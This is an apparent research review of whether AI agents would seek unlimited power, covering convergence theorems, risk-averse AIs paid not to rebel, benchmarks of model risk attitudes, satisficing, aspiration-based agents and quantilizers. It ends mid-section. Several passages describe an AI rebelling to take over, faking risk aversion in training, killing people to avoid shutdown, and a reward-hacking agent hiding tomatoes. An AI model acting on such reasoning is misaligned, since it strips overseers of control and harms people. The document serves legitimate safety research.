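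The critics also suggest a case where Gallow's biases would not matter much. An agent has a long series of moves, each of which changes the world slightly, and it can use the first move to make all the later ones more powerful. It has as many choices as before, but most goals would seem to benefit from the more powerful moves. The critics are right that even odds between complete plans don't count against convergence. But whether acquiring resources is like building tools still depends on the situation, because it can take time, involve risk or spoil something the agent wants. Gallow says that a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money.

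### When power predicts behavior

Tarsney finds more truth in the idea of convergence than Gallow does. He defines power by the lotteries an agent can choose from, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with randomly drawn goals is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set also extends past the smaller one in every direction, almost every such agent strictly prefers it and would accept at least a small risk of something worse to get it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might enlarge an agent's set of lotteries in this way. He calls this connection more tenuous because it assumes that these resources help with any goal.

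Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can take one of two positions. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. If one outcome is worth 0 to the agent and the rest are worth 1, it prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 5/6. If one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0, it prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 rather than 1/3. The first position gives the agent more power to prevent the worst outcome and the second gives it more power to bring about the best, so which it prefers depends on its goals. Tarsney uses examples like this to prove that no measure of power can rank all positions and always predict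 which of two a random agent is likelier to choose.

Tarsney makes an exception for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Most maximizers would want such power unless they could already expect a very good outcome without it or would have to give up a lot to seek it. In a world with many powerful agents, where none can hope for so much power, we can predict much less from convergence. An agent that had the only working probes in an empty galaxy would be closer to the exception than a company with competitors. But if its goals concerned only one planet, it could have near-absolute power over everything it cared about without leaving that planet.

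### Trained goals

Thorstad separates three claims, each stronger than the last, that people often treat as one. The first is that power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them. The second is that such agents would pursue power. The third, which the argument for an AI catastrophe needs, is that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently if they succeeded. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent could disempower humanity without expanding limitlessly, or expand limitlessly without disempowering humanity. But the claim that advanced agents would expand limitlessly is also about how far they would go, and the theorems do not establish it.

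Informal arguments try to fill the gap by pointing out that training can go wrong. Thorstad agrees that it can. One agent, rewarded for leaving few tomatoes visibly unwatered, learned to put a bucket over its head. But an AI system that slightly overvalued green tea would also be misaligned, and it wouldn't need to take over the world. The argument requires goals so badly wrong that satisfying them could outweigh the disempowerment of humanity. Thorstad doubts that training will produce such goals, partly because language models understand a good deal about morality. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused and explained why. Its refusal is weak evidence about what an agent would do if it had the power to act, but it counts against the idea that an advanced system would fail to understand what people meant.

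He also argues that we learn little about trained agents by permuting their goals. Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives values that rank robbing her first, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the share of permutations that favor a crime, without making the person any more likely to commit one. Training, like upbringing, can make some goals much more probable than others.

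That could make agents more restrained than random goals would, or less. Turner and colleagues note that designers try to specify good rewards, but warn that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. If each state's reward is drawn independently, an agent that values 50 paperclips has no reason to value 51 more. But people often want more of something. Thorstad mentions the instruction to maximize the time people spend watching videos. An agent that took this as its final goal could use additional resources for a very long time. An agent trained to finish a limited task and then stop might have much less use for additional resources.

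Even if we knew the reward, we would not know the agent's goal. Turner and Tadepalli point out that reward changes a neural network during training, but the resulting agent does not necessarily try to maximize reward, especially in unfamiliar situations. Tarsney leaves open whether the goals of real AI agents will be close to random. To predict whether a trained agent will expand, we need evidence about what training produces, which none of these theorems provides.

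### From more options to more galaxies

Assigning a separate random value to every possible arrangement of every galaxy gives a stronger result. Hardly any of these random goals would rank the present arrangement highest, so nearly every agent would prefer to change something if it could do so without giving anything up. But this assumes that the agent cares about the exact arrangement of galaxies it may never visit, so the result doesn't apply to an agent whose goal concerns only a single house.

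The theorems also count the goals for which an action is better without measuring how much better it is. Suppose an agent can reach a million end states with the resources of its own solar system, and 999 million more if it expands. If rewards are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, expansion leads to a better end state for 99.9% of reward functions. But the best end state at home is, on average, only about a millionth short of the maximum reward, so expansion can add very little. If expansion also had a one-in-100,000 chance of leaving the agent with a reward of 0, it would be the better choice for only about one reward function in 22,000. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a tiny risk can reverse a large majority.

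The theorems therefore support a tendency to keep options open when the agent gives up little by doing so and the options differ in ways it cares about. They support a tendency to acquire resources only in cases where the resources widen the agent's options enough to justify what it gives up to get them. Unlimited expansion requires a further condition, such as a goal that the agent cannot come close to satisfying with the resources it has at home.

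## Which goals give little reason to keep acquiring resources?

An agent gains little from expanding if it can nearly satisfy its goal with the resources it has at home. This is possible for some goals because utility has a ceiling, or because each further unit of resources is worth less than the one before. Other goals concern only the near future or a single place. But an agent with any of these goals still wants to be sure of achieving it, and it can use almost any amount of resources to become more certain.

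### Enough clips but never enough certainty

A bounded utility function never exceeds some fixed value, however much the agent obtains. The customer who asked for 100 paperclips might give the agent a utility function that equals 1 if there are at least 100 clips and 0 otherwise. The table shows the four plans' scores under this function and two others, where $n$ is the number of clips.

| Plan | 1 if $n \ge 100$, otherwise 0 | $1-e^{-0.01n}$ | $\ln(1+n)$ |
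|---|---|---|---|
| WORKSHOP | 0.99 | 0.626 | 4.57 |
| FACTORY | 0.95 | 0.950 | 13.1 |
| GUARD | 0.999 | 0.631 | 4.61 |
| PROBES | 0.5 | 0.500 | 46.1 |

In the first column, expected utility equals the probability of making at least 100 clips. PROBES now comes last, but the agent picks GUARD, seizing everything around the bench to raise its chance of success from 99% to 99.9%.

GUARD yields the same clips as WORKSHOP with a higher probability, so any utility function that counts only clips, and prefers 100 to none, ranks GUARD above WORKSHOP. To prefer WORKSHOP, the agent must also assign some penalty to seizing its surroundings. If its utility has a ceiling, that penalty can be small, and anything above 0.009 would be enough here. Once the agent is 99.9% sure of its clips, the rest of the universe can add at most 0.001 to its utility. Without a ceiling, a large enough gain outweighs any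 fixed penalty.

The function in the second column also has a ceiling of 1, but approaches it gradually. At 100 clips the agent is only 63% of the way there, so it accepts FACTORY's higher risk of failure to get a million. A steeper curve would make extra clips matter less, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because once the 0.01 in the exponent rises above about 0.03, the agent switches to GUARD and pursues too much security instead of too many clips.

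Under the logarithmic goal in the third column, each extra clip adds less value than the last, but the total has no ceiling, and the agent again prefers PROBES. It would want at least a one-in-seven chance of success, whereas an agent that values every clip equally would accept almost any odds. This extra caution is still a poor safeguard if the probes are likely to work.

### Goals limited in time or space

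An agent that cares mostly about the near future has little use for distant galaxies if it discounts at a constant yearly rate, but discounting need not take this form. A questionnaire that psychologists use to measure impatience assumes that a reward of $A$ after $D$ days is worth

$$V=\frac{A}{1+kD}$$

where a larger $k$ means more impatience. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports a $k$ of 0.0016 for versions of Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.013 for people in an earlier study. At those rates, $100 a year from now is worth about $63 to the models and $17 to the people.

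On this curve, resources a million years away keep about one part in 600,000 of their value at the models' rate, and one part in five million at the human rate. A galaxy of 100 billion stars that far away would still be worth thousands of stars today to an agent that valued every star equally. Nobody has measured discounting over such periods, so this is an extrapolation, but it suggests the shape of the curve may matter more than how impatient an agent seems in everyday choices.

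Impatience also gives an agent no reason to leave nearby resources alone. An agent whose goal expires on Friday has no use for probes that arrive later, but it might still seize the resources around it before then.

Concern for a single place has the same weakness, because an agent that wants only to preserve one garden can still use outside resources to defend it. How much it takes depends on the danger. A fixed amount of equipment might be enough to protect the garden from falling rocks, but an enemy that keeps growing may force the agent to grow too, even though it wants nothing beyond the garden.

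### Paying an agent not to gamble

Developers might accidentally create an AI system that wants to make paperclips and is considering a rebellion to take over the universe. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, the philosophers Thornley and MacAskill (2026) propose making it possible to pay such a system to cooperate. If the AI values every clip equally, can turn resources into clips at a constant rate and thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, people would have to offer it more than half the universe, even if it were certain they would keep their promise. If it thought there was only a 51% chance that they would, they would have to offer about 98%.

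They therefore recommend training AI systems to be risk-averse in resources, meaning that each further unit is worth less to them, whatever their final goals turn out to be. Such a system would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The particular form they suggest is constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

$$u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}$$

Here $w$ is the agent's wealth, including the present value of its future payments, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly extra wealth stops mattering. With $\alpha=0.01$ per dollar, this is the second curve in the table, with dollars in place of clips.

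Suppose a failed rebellion would leave the AI with nothing, and a successful one would give it so much that its utility would be practically 1. Rebelling then has an expected utility of 0.5. If the AI cooperates, it expects $x$ dollars with probability 0.51 and nothing otherwise, so it prefers to cooperate when

$$0.51\,(1-e^{-0.01x})>0.5$$

This requires $e^{-0.01x}$ to be less than 0.01/0.51, or 1/51, which gives

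$$x>100\ln 51\approx 393.2$$

Thornley and MacAskill put the payment at about $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, a wage of about 10 cents a day would be enough. They recommend paying much more, to leave a margin for error and because AI systems may have interests that matter morally.

More generally, if the AI expects payment with probability $p$ and a successful rebellion with probability $q$, the payment must exceed

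$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{p}{p-q}$$

With $q$ at 50%, raising $p$ from 51% to 90% cuts the price from $394 to about $81. If $p$ is no higher than $q$, no payment is large enough. The AI cares much more about whether people will pay than about how much they offer. For the same reason, a rival that the AI thinks is only 50% likely to pay could not outbid the $394 offer, even by promising the AI the whole universe.

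A CARA agent makes the same choices whether it is rich or poor, because adding wealth $w_0$ to every outcome multiplies each term $e^{-\alpha w}$ by the same number, $e^{-\alpha w_0}$. It would therefore not become bolder as its wages accumulated, and trainers could work out which gamble it ought to choose without knowing how much it thinks it owns.

A wide range of values for $\alpha$ would work. If $\alpha$ were 10,000 times smaller, the agent would be almost risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, but $3.94 million would still buy its cooperation. That is about $1,000 a day, which Thornley and MacAskill think would be affordable for a superintelligence's labor.

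Such an agent would be very reluctant to risk what it had. If it has $10,000 and an $\alpha$ of 0.01, its utility is so close to the maximum that all the other resources in the universe could add only about $4\times10^{-44}$. It would turn them down if taking them carried a greater chance than that of losing everything. But it would accept them if they came with no risk or cost, since it always prefers more to less. Thornley and MacAskill acknowledge that an agent that doesn't want resources at all might be better. They doubt that training could easily produce one, because many training tasks reward acquiring resources, so they propose shaping the agent's desire for resources instead.

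### Where the payments fail

An AI powerful enough to be nearly certain that a rebellion would succeed would rebel, because it could not be even more confident that people would pay it. Thornley and MacAskill hope instead to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could reveal their real goals and help with safety research in return for payment. Critics reply that these deals may only postpone a rebellion until the AI is stronger. Whether they do more than that depends on how much people learn from the disclosures and research before then.

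Too much risk aversion would also be a problem, because an AI that is unlikely to attempt a takeover might still commit many small thefts. Suppose an AI has a 51% chance of earning $394 if it cooperates and a 99% chance of getting $10 if it steals. With an $\alpha$ of 0.01 it cooperates, since stealing has an expected utility of only 0.09. Once $\alpha$ rises above about 0.07, it prefers to steal, because $10 already gives it more than half of all the utility it could ever have.

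Threats can make resources valuable again. The CARA curve flattens as wealth grows, but it gets ever steeper as wealth falls. Thornley and MacAskill imagine an AI that wants blue paperclips to exist and red ones not to, with a utility of $1-e^{-0.01p}$, where $p$ is the number of blue clips minus the number of red ones. With 2,000 red clips and no blue ones, its utility is about −485 million. To avoid a one-in-100-million chance of that outcome, the AI would give up a near certainty of any number of blue clips.

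Such an AI may cooperate even when taking over the world would prevent a catastrophe. In Thornley and MacAskill's example, there is a 20% chance that someone will make 2,000 red clips. A successful rebellion would prevent this, so rebelling cuts the chance to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the chance stays at 20%, but in 51% of those cases it has been paid and can make 394 blue clips, which leaves the outcome only about a fiftieth as bad. The chance that the red clips are made and the AI has not been paid is 9.8%, slightly lower than the 10% if it rebels, so it cooperates.

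The answer works only if the AI can still use its payment when the catastrophe happens. If the danger is an enemy that would confiscate or destroy whatever the AI had bought, the payment doesn't help, and the AI has to compare a 20% chance of catastrophe with a 10% chance, so it would rebel. Critics also worry that hostile people or machines could easily manipulate an agent so afraid of losses.

Thornley and MacAskill warn against combining constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) with the goal of maximizing human welfare. Such an AI might refuse to do something very beneficial because of a tiny risk of disaster, or might even try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a worse fate. They think risk aversion fits better with goals such as following instructions within limits.

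It is also unclear whether training can produce the intended preferences. Developers can safely offer an AI only small gambles, but its attitude toward a chance of taking over the world is what matters. An ambitious AI that understood it was in training might pretend to be risk-averse. Thornley and MacAskill are cautiously optimistic because the correct choice between two gambles is easy to calculate and many degrees of risk aversion would be enough. (They also argue that an agent would have no reason to abandon CARA on reflection.)

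### Keeping quantities in balance

Some goals require the right amount of something, such as keeping enough water in the body but not too much. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models can pursue such goals over many steps. They used two small models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in four text-based simulations. Each model played each simulation ten times for 100 steps, and saw its past actions and a separate score for each objective.

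Both models could usually keep one randomly changing quantity near its target. With two independent quantities, they sometimes controlled one while the other kept growing. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to the second quantity at step 31, then 20, 25 and so on, with a few interruptions. By the end, this quantity was 10,978 above its target of 100. At step 99, the model earned 325 points for consuming the resource and lost about 110,000 for exceeding the target.

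In another simulation, the models divided up to ten units per step between two totals. Adding to either total brought diminishing returns, and there was a penalty for letting the totals become unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by dividing the units fairly evenly, but from step 11 it put all ten into the same total, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. Telling the models to balance the totals improved their performance but didn't eliminate the problem.

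Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several possible reasons why the models in these runs acted like agents that always want more. The models may have copied patterns in their own recent actions, or fallen back on maximizing when they were unsure. Their training may also have added up different rewards in a way that made balance unnecessary. The regular increases of five in the first example fit copying especially well. In a fourth simulation, about harvesting a renewable resource, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much. But GPT-4o mini took too little, often repeating the same few amounts while the stock stayed full, which a general desire for more would not explain.

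Pihlakas and Kuriakose present selected runs without failure rates, and both models they tested are far behind current ones. Their results show that a model can pursue a bounded goal correctly for dozens of steps and then stop doing so, even when its scores make the mistake obvious, but not how often newer models fail this way.

### How current models treat risk

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured risk attitudes in more recent models by asking them to choose between a sure amount and an even chance of a low or high payoff. Varying the sure amount revealed each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount it treated as equal in value to the gamble. For an even chance of 0 or 20 tokens, which is worth 10 on average, the certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6's result counts as risk-neutral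 under the test. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models increasingly just calculate the expected value. Older models were also closer to neutral when the researchers had them explain their reasoning.

Higher stakes made the newest models more cautious. The researchers raised the expected value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million. The gamble always had an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its expected value. They measured how much expected value each model would give up to avoid the risk.

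| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |

Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of neutral throughout.

This increase is far smaller than CARA would produce. A CARA agent that gave up 5% at $10 would give up almost 50% at $10 million and so accept barely more than the worst outcome. An agent with logarithmic utility and no other wealth would give up about 13% at any scale, which is close to the figures for Opus 5 and Gemini at the highest stakes. A logarithmic agent would still choose PROBES, so this much caution is not evidence of a ceiling.

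Mikaelson and colleagues also told models that their tokens would determine a real benefit, such as extra processors for the model or money for a person. Twenty of the 42 comparisons showed a statistically reliable change, and in 18 of those the model became more cautious. GPT-5.6 didn't respond at all. The researchers could not say whether any model believed the benefits were real. They also tested only even odds, whereas a decision to expand might involve a very small chance of an enormous gain or loss.

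Other tests have found more risk aversion. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different average returns and levels of risk, and all twelve were risk-averse. But reordering the options or adding a clearly worse one could strengthen or weaken a model's preference. The models had to answer with a single token (a unit of text), so they couldn't write out calculations. That may help explain why they seemed less risk-neutral than the newest models in the other test.

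Ordinary safety training may make models more cautious. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty increased risk aversion. A 10% higher score on ethics went with a 2% to 8% lower appetite for risk. But the trend toward risk neutrality in OpenAI's models suggests that other changes can outweigh this effect.

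### Training for risk aversion

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned from small gambles carries over to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B on prizes of up to $100, then offered it hypothetical choices between a likely moderate payoff and a less likely astronomical one. Before training, it took the safer option about 2% of the time. This rose to about 70% after training on examples of risk-averse answers, 52% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% when they adjusted the model's internal activity while it ran.

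The caution generalized across 98 orders of magnitude, but even the best versions gambled about a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet a reliable failsafe. An AI with many opportunities to rebel would need to refuse far more consistently.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried giving models a general disposition instead of examples of correct choices. They wrote short descriptions of a risk-averse character, including the CARA formula with an $\alpha$ of 0.01, and trained four models to answer as they would if given such a description. An agent with that $\alpha$ values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so it should choose a sure $40 over that gamble. But it should still prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5.

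The new method did best when the questions changed form, for instance when words replaced numerical probabilities or the model had to act through a software tool. On these tests, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained on example choices. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model was also too cautious on every question that tested whether it would accept a gamble barely worth taking.

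As a side effect, the training made all four models more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. An agent that acted on this preference would have less reason to launch probes that take millions of years to arrive, but it could also find a quick theft more tempting than a wage paid over many years.

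## Can an agent be built to settle for good enough?

An agent whose utility has a ceiling still searches for the best plan, so it may seize everything around it to become slightly more certain of reaching that ceiling. Designers could instead change how the agent chooses, so that it settles for a plan that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), suggested that people often choose this way. Standard theory required a person to know every option, its possible results, and how likely and valuable each result would be. Simon saw no evidence that anyone manages this in a choice of any complexity. In chess, eight moves by each side allow about $10^{24}$ sequences. By looking only for a clearly won position, Simon needed to examine fewer than 100 sequences in each of two games he tried.

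He called this method satisficing. The chooser has an idea of how good an option ought to be, called an aspiration level, and takes the first option that reaches it.

### Not looking further, and turning down more

Simon's satisficer settles because it has limited information and computing power. In one of his examples, a man selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable. He would prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but if offers arrive one at a time, he has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon added that aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. In the long run, the result might even match the best possible choice, once the time and effort of searching are counted. This would not restrain an advanced agent much, because its aspirations would keep rising if it could search with little effort and found resources everywhere.

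Slote noticed that economists had defended only the habit of not seeking something better. He quotes Simon's remark that a firm with several options above its aspiration level will choose the best one it knows of. Slote's moderate people, like his fairy-tale hero, turn down something better even when they know they could have it. If Simon's firm were shown all four plans for making 100 paperclips, it would pick the best, while an agent like Slote's hero could choose WORKSHOP knowing that FACTORY would make far more. An advanced agent will often know about the bigger plans, so it would need the hero's disposition in order to settle for a smaller one. But Slote does not supply a rule that an engineer could program.

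### Three rules with the same name

People use "satisficing" for at least three rules. Under Simon's rule, an agent examines options in turn and stops at the first acceptable one. *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than 60 years of research, also describes a search for an option that meets an aspiration level. Under a second rule, the agent accepts any option whose expected utility reaches a set level, without a search. Under a third, the agent maximizes a utility that has a ceiling, so it is a maximizer and picks GUARD.

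Simon's paper helps explain why the rules became confused. He gives satisfactory outcomes a value of 1 and all others 0, and remarks that this can approximate a utility function in which further gains soon stop mattering much. But a maximizer with these values picks the option most likely to give a 1, while Simon's rule allows any option that is certain to give a 1. None of the four paperclip plans qualifies under Simon's rule, because even GUARD fails once in a thousand tries. To use the rule under uncertainty, someone has to decide what probability of a satisfactory outcome is high enough.

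| Required chance of at least 100 clips | Plans that pass |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | WORKSHOP, FACTORY, GUARD, PROBES |
| 0.9 | WORKSHOP, FACTORY, GUARD |
| 0.97 | WORKSHOP, GUARD |
| 0.995 | GUARD |

No level in the table leaves only WORKSHOP, because a minimum can exclude a plan for achieving too little but not for doing too much. At 0.9, three very different plans pass and the rule doesn't determine which one the agent will take. At 0.995, the rule requires the takeover. Setting the level in expected clips doesn't help, since all four plans pass at 99 and only WORKSHOP fails at 99.5.

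Simon knew that his rule might allow several answers. A chess player who finds a forced checkmate usually plays it without looking for another, and Simon admitted that no theory predicts which moves a player will examine first. The man selling his house considers offers in the order buyers make them, but an agent that makes up its own plans sets the order itself. If it starts with simple plans, it will probably stop at WORKSHOP, but if it starts with its most powerful tools, it may stop at GUARD. If it picks at random from the three plans that pass at 0.9, it has a two-thirds chance of choosing FACTORY or GUARD. That chance grows if the agent can think of many ways to seize its surroundings and only one way to use a bench. The theorem on satisficers and power relies on this kind of counting.

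Simon also considered what happens when no option is good enough. The chooser can lower its aspirations or look for more options, and Simon called an organism more persistent the more it relies on looking. Suppose an agent requires a 0.995 chance of success and has thought only of WORKSHOP and FACTORY. It could lower its requirement a little and settle for WORKSHOP, but a persistent agent would keep looking until it found GUARD.

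Some later rules do settle which acceptable option the agent takes. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, analyze an agent that repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. It gives machine $i$ the score

$$I_i=\rho_i\,(\bar r_i-S)$$

and plays the machine with the highest score. Here $\rho_i$ is the share of past plays that went to the machine, $\bar r_i$ is its average payout so far and $S$ is the aspiration level. Say that machine A has had 80% of the plays and pays 0.7 on average, while machine B has had 20% and pays 0.9. With $S$ at 0.6, both are acceptable, and A wins by 0.08 to 0.06 because the agent has tried it more.

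This preference for the familiar depends on setting $S$ at the right level. With $S$ at 0.8, midway between the two payouts, only B is acceptable, and Shinriki and colleagues point out that satisficing then amounts to optimizing. With $S$ at 0.95, neither machine is good enough, and the agent never settles. If the averages stayed the same, it would keep playing A about one time in six, even though B is better. An agent with an unreachable target could therefore be as restless as one with no limit.

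### Aiming for a range

SatisfIA, a research project led by Jobst Heitzig at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents that try to keep certain quantities within ranges, called aspirations, which have an upper limit as well as a lower one. For example, an AI system managing the climate might have to keep warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global economic output, instead of maximizing some function of temperature and output.

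If the customer asks for between 95 and 105 clips on average, WORKSHOP and GUARD pass, while FACTORY and PROBES produce far too many. But an extreme plan can also pass, because an agent that launched PROBES with a probability of $2\times10^{-38}$ and otherwise did nothing would make 100 clips on average. *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, one of the project's posts, describes a worse case, where an agent restores the average temperature by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

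The algorithm in that post avoids this where it can by choosing intermediate actions and adjusting its target as it goes. Before acting, the agent uses its model of the world to calculate the lowest and highest average totals it could still get from each state and after each action. In the post's example, a household robot wants 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market and buy one or two packs of three, for an average of between 3 and 6. It can take a bus that arrives in time with a probability of 2/3, for an average of between 2 and 4. Or it can stay at home and get none.

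The bus range includes 2.5, so the robot can take the bus with certainty. It then has to decide what to aim for if it arrives. The target of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so the new target lies a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, at 3.75. In general, if action $a$ in state $s$ has the target $E(s,a)$ and leads to state $s'$, the new target is

$$E(s')=\underline V(s')+\lambda\,\big(\overline V(s')-\underline V(s')\big),\qquad \lambda=\frac{E(s,a)-\underline Q(s,a)}{\overline Q(s,a)-\underline Q(s,a)}$$

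where $\underline Q$ and $\overline Q$ are the lowest and highest averages possible after the action, and $\underline V$ and $\overline V$ are those possible from the new state. At the market the robot buys one pack with a probability of 3/4 and two packs with a probability of 1/4, which gives 3.75 on average. Since it arrives only two thirds of the time, the overall average is 2.5. The post proves that this always works if the world model is correct and the original target is achievable.

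The robot could also have combined walking with staying at home. If it walked and bought one pack with a probability of 5/6, and otherwise stayed at home, it would again get 2.5 on average. The main attraction of the design is that the agent can choose among such combinations to act more safely.

### Several quantities at once

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to any number of quantities. A target might be ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. With $d$ quantities, the target is a region in $d$-dimensional space, and so is the set of averages the agent can achieve. The achievable region can have a complicated shape, so the algorithm instead uses a simpler region inside it with $d+1$ corners (a triangle for two quantities). Each corner is the result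 of following one fixed policy.

At each step, the agent picks one action freely and one action in the direction of each corner. It moves a copy of its target region into the region achievable after each of these actions, shrinking the copy if it doesn't fit. It then calculates probabilities that make the freely chosen action as likely as possible while the other actions compensate to keep the overall average on target.

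The quantities can also be probabilities. A customer could ask for at least a 0.98 chance of 100 clips and at most a 0.01 chance of a footprint above 10. Of the four plans, only WORKSHOP meets both conditions, but the customer has to think of the footprint and know how to measure it.

Without a condition like that, an upper limit on clips restricts how many the agent makes more than how it makes them. An agent could build the factory and run it for a minute, or seize its surroundings and then make exactly 100 clips. It wouldn't need to do either, but the target wouldn't prevent it, so it matters a great deal that the agent is free to choose its actions.

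### Choosing safely within the target

Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for that choice. The agent could prefer actions that make its results less variable, or that resemble what people do in similar tasks. They also propose limiting its "disordering potential", the greatest unpredictability it could cause from a given state onward if it tried. They measure this by Shannon entropy, which is higher the less predictable the future is:

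$$H(s)=\log\sum_a e^{H(s,a)}$$

where $H(s,a)$ is the average unpredictability still to come after action $a$, including chance events the agent doesn't control. For a last choice between two actions with certain results, $H$ is about 0.7, and for a last choice among a million it is about 13.8. An agent with self-copying probes would score very high because it could send them almost anywhere. But the measure ignores how much the differences matter. If the world model tracks individual cards, the ability to shuffle a deck into any order scores 156, while the choice of whether to burn down a house might score 0.7.

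Simple criteria can also produce the extreme actions they are meant to prevent. The project's designers considered an agent that has a week to collect 14 apples and can pick at most six a day. When they told it to keep its target away from the extremes of what was achievable, it picked six apples on each of the first two days, two on the third and then rested. When they penalized large daily harvests instead, it did nothing for four days, then picked two, six and six. Neither rule took later days into account, so the designers turned to criteria that do, including disordering potential.

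Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimizing any of these measures, because the agent would again be optimizing a function that may be faulty. They suggest that the agent choose at random, with safer actions more likely. In their formula, with sensitivity set to 1, an action whose total penalty is 10 points higher than another's is about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen. But an agent that faced such a choice a million times would still take the worse action about 45 times. Taking an irreversible action even once, such as launching self-copying probes, could be enough to start an expansion, so the designers would have to exclude such actions or make their penalty enormous.

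### Cost and tests

The computation needed before the agent starts is proportional to the number of possible transitions between states. The computation at each later step is proportional to the number of available actions and does not depend on the number of states. This is little computation for a planning method, but the number of states can grow very quickly. Dima and colleagues tested part of the algorithm on random branching worlds where each step had four possible continuations. After ten steps there are about a million end states, and after 20 there would be about a trillion.

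In these worlds they measured how many policies the algorithm had to try before it found suitable corners. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of quantities from one to eight, and the average was always below $2d+1$, or 17 for eight quantities. They have not proved that this bound holds generally. They also show a single run in which an agent moves around a five-by-five grid for ten steps, collecting two kinds of points, and its target shrinks smoothly to a single point inside the original region. These tests show that the algorithm can run efficiently and stay on target in small worlds, but they don't measure whether the agent is safer than a maximizer.

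The guarantee also assumes that the agent knows the probabilities of all transitions, sees the whole state and never returns to an earlier one. Preliminary experiments suggest that an agent with a single quantity to control could learn what it needs to know. But *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* insists that people write the decision rule by hand, which rules out using one large neural network to choose the actions. Developers therefore can't simply add the design to a language model that acts as an agent. The introduction also leaves aside whether such an agent might get others to maximize on its behalf.

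### When a modest target causes conflict

Critics object that maximization isn't the main problem. An agent that wanted only a few trillion paperclips could still be deadly if people planned to shut it down, because the surest way to get its paperclips might be to kill those people.

The designers reply that aspirations may be necessary for safety, but that they never meant them as a complete solution. They would also set the required chance of success well below 100%, so that the agent has no reason to try to make success certain. If the agent needs only a 98% chance of making 100 clips, WORKSHOP is enough and GUARD has no advantage. But if people's opposition cut WORKSHOP's chance to 50%, GUARD might be the only plan that still met the target.

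In that case, the designers say, the agent should refuse the task. They see a conflict between an AI system's task and other people's interests as ultimately one between the person who set the task and everyone else. For the most powerful systems, they suggest a human jury might have to approve each plan. Refusing the right tasks requires some understanding of what other people want, but the project began partly from doubt that anyone could write human values down as a formula. Recognizing a serious conflict should be easier than ranking every possible future, but the algorithm doesn't do this. Another system, or the jury, would have to decide which targets the agent may pursue.

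## What does a quantilizer guarantee?

An agent that accepts any good-enough plan may still choose an extreme one. In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an agent that considers the plans people might try, keeps the best few percent and picks one of those at random. People who need paperclips hardly ever seize the surrounding land, so the agent would hardly ever do it either. Taylor proved a limit on how much more often the agent could do it than people do.

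### Picking from the top fraction

A quantilizer needs a base distribution $D$, which gives the probability that a trusted source would take each action. It also needs a utility function and a fraction $q$. It ranks the actions by expected utility and works down from the best until the base probabilities of the actions it has kept add up to $q$. Then it picks one of these at random, choosing action $a$ with probability

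$$Q(a)=\frac{D(a)}{q}$$

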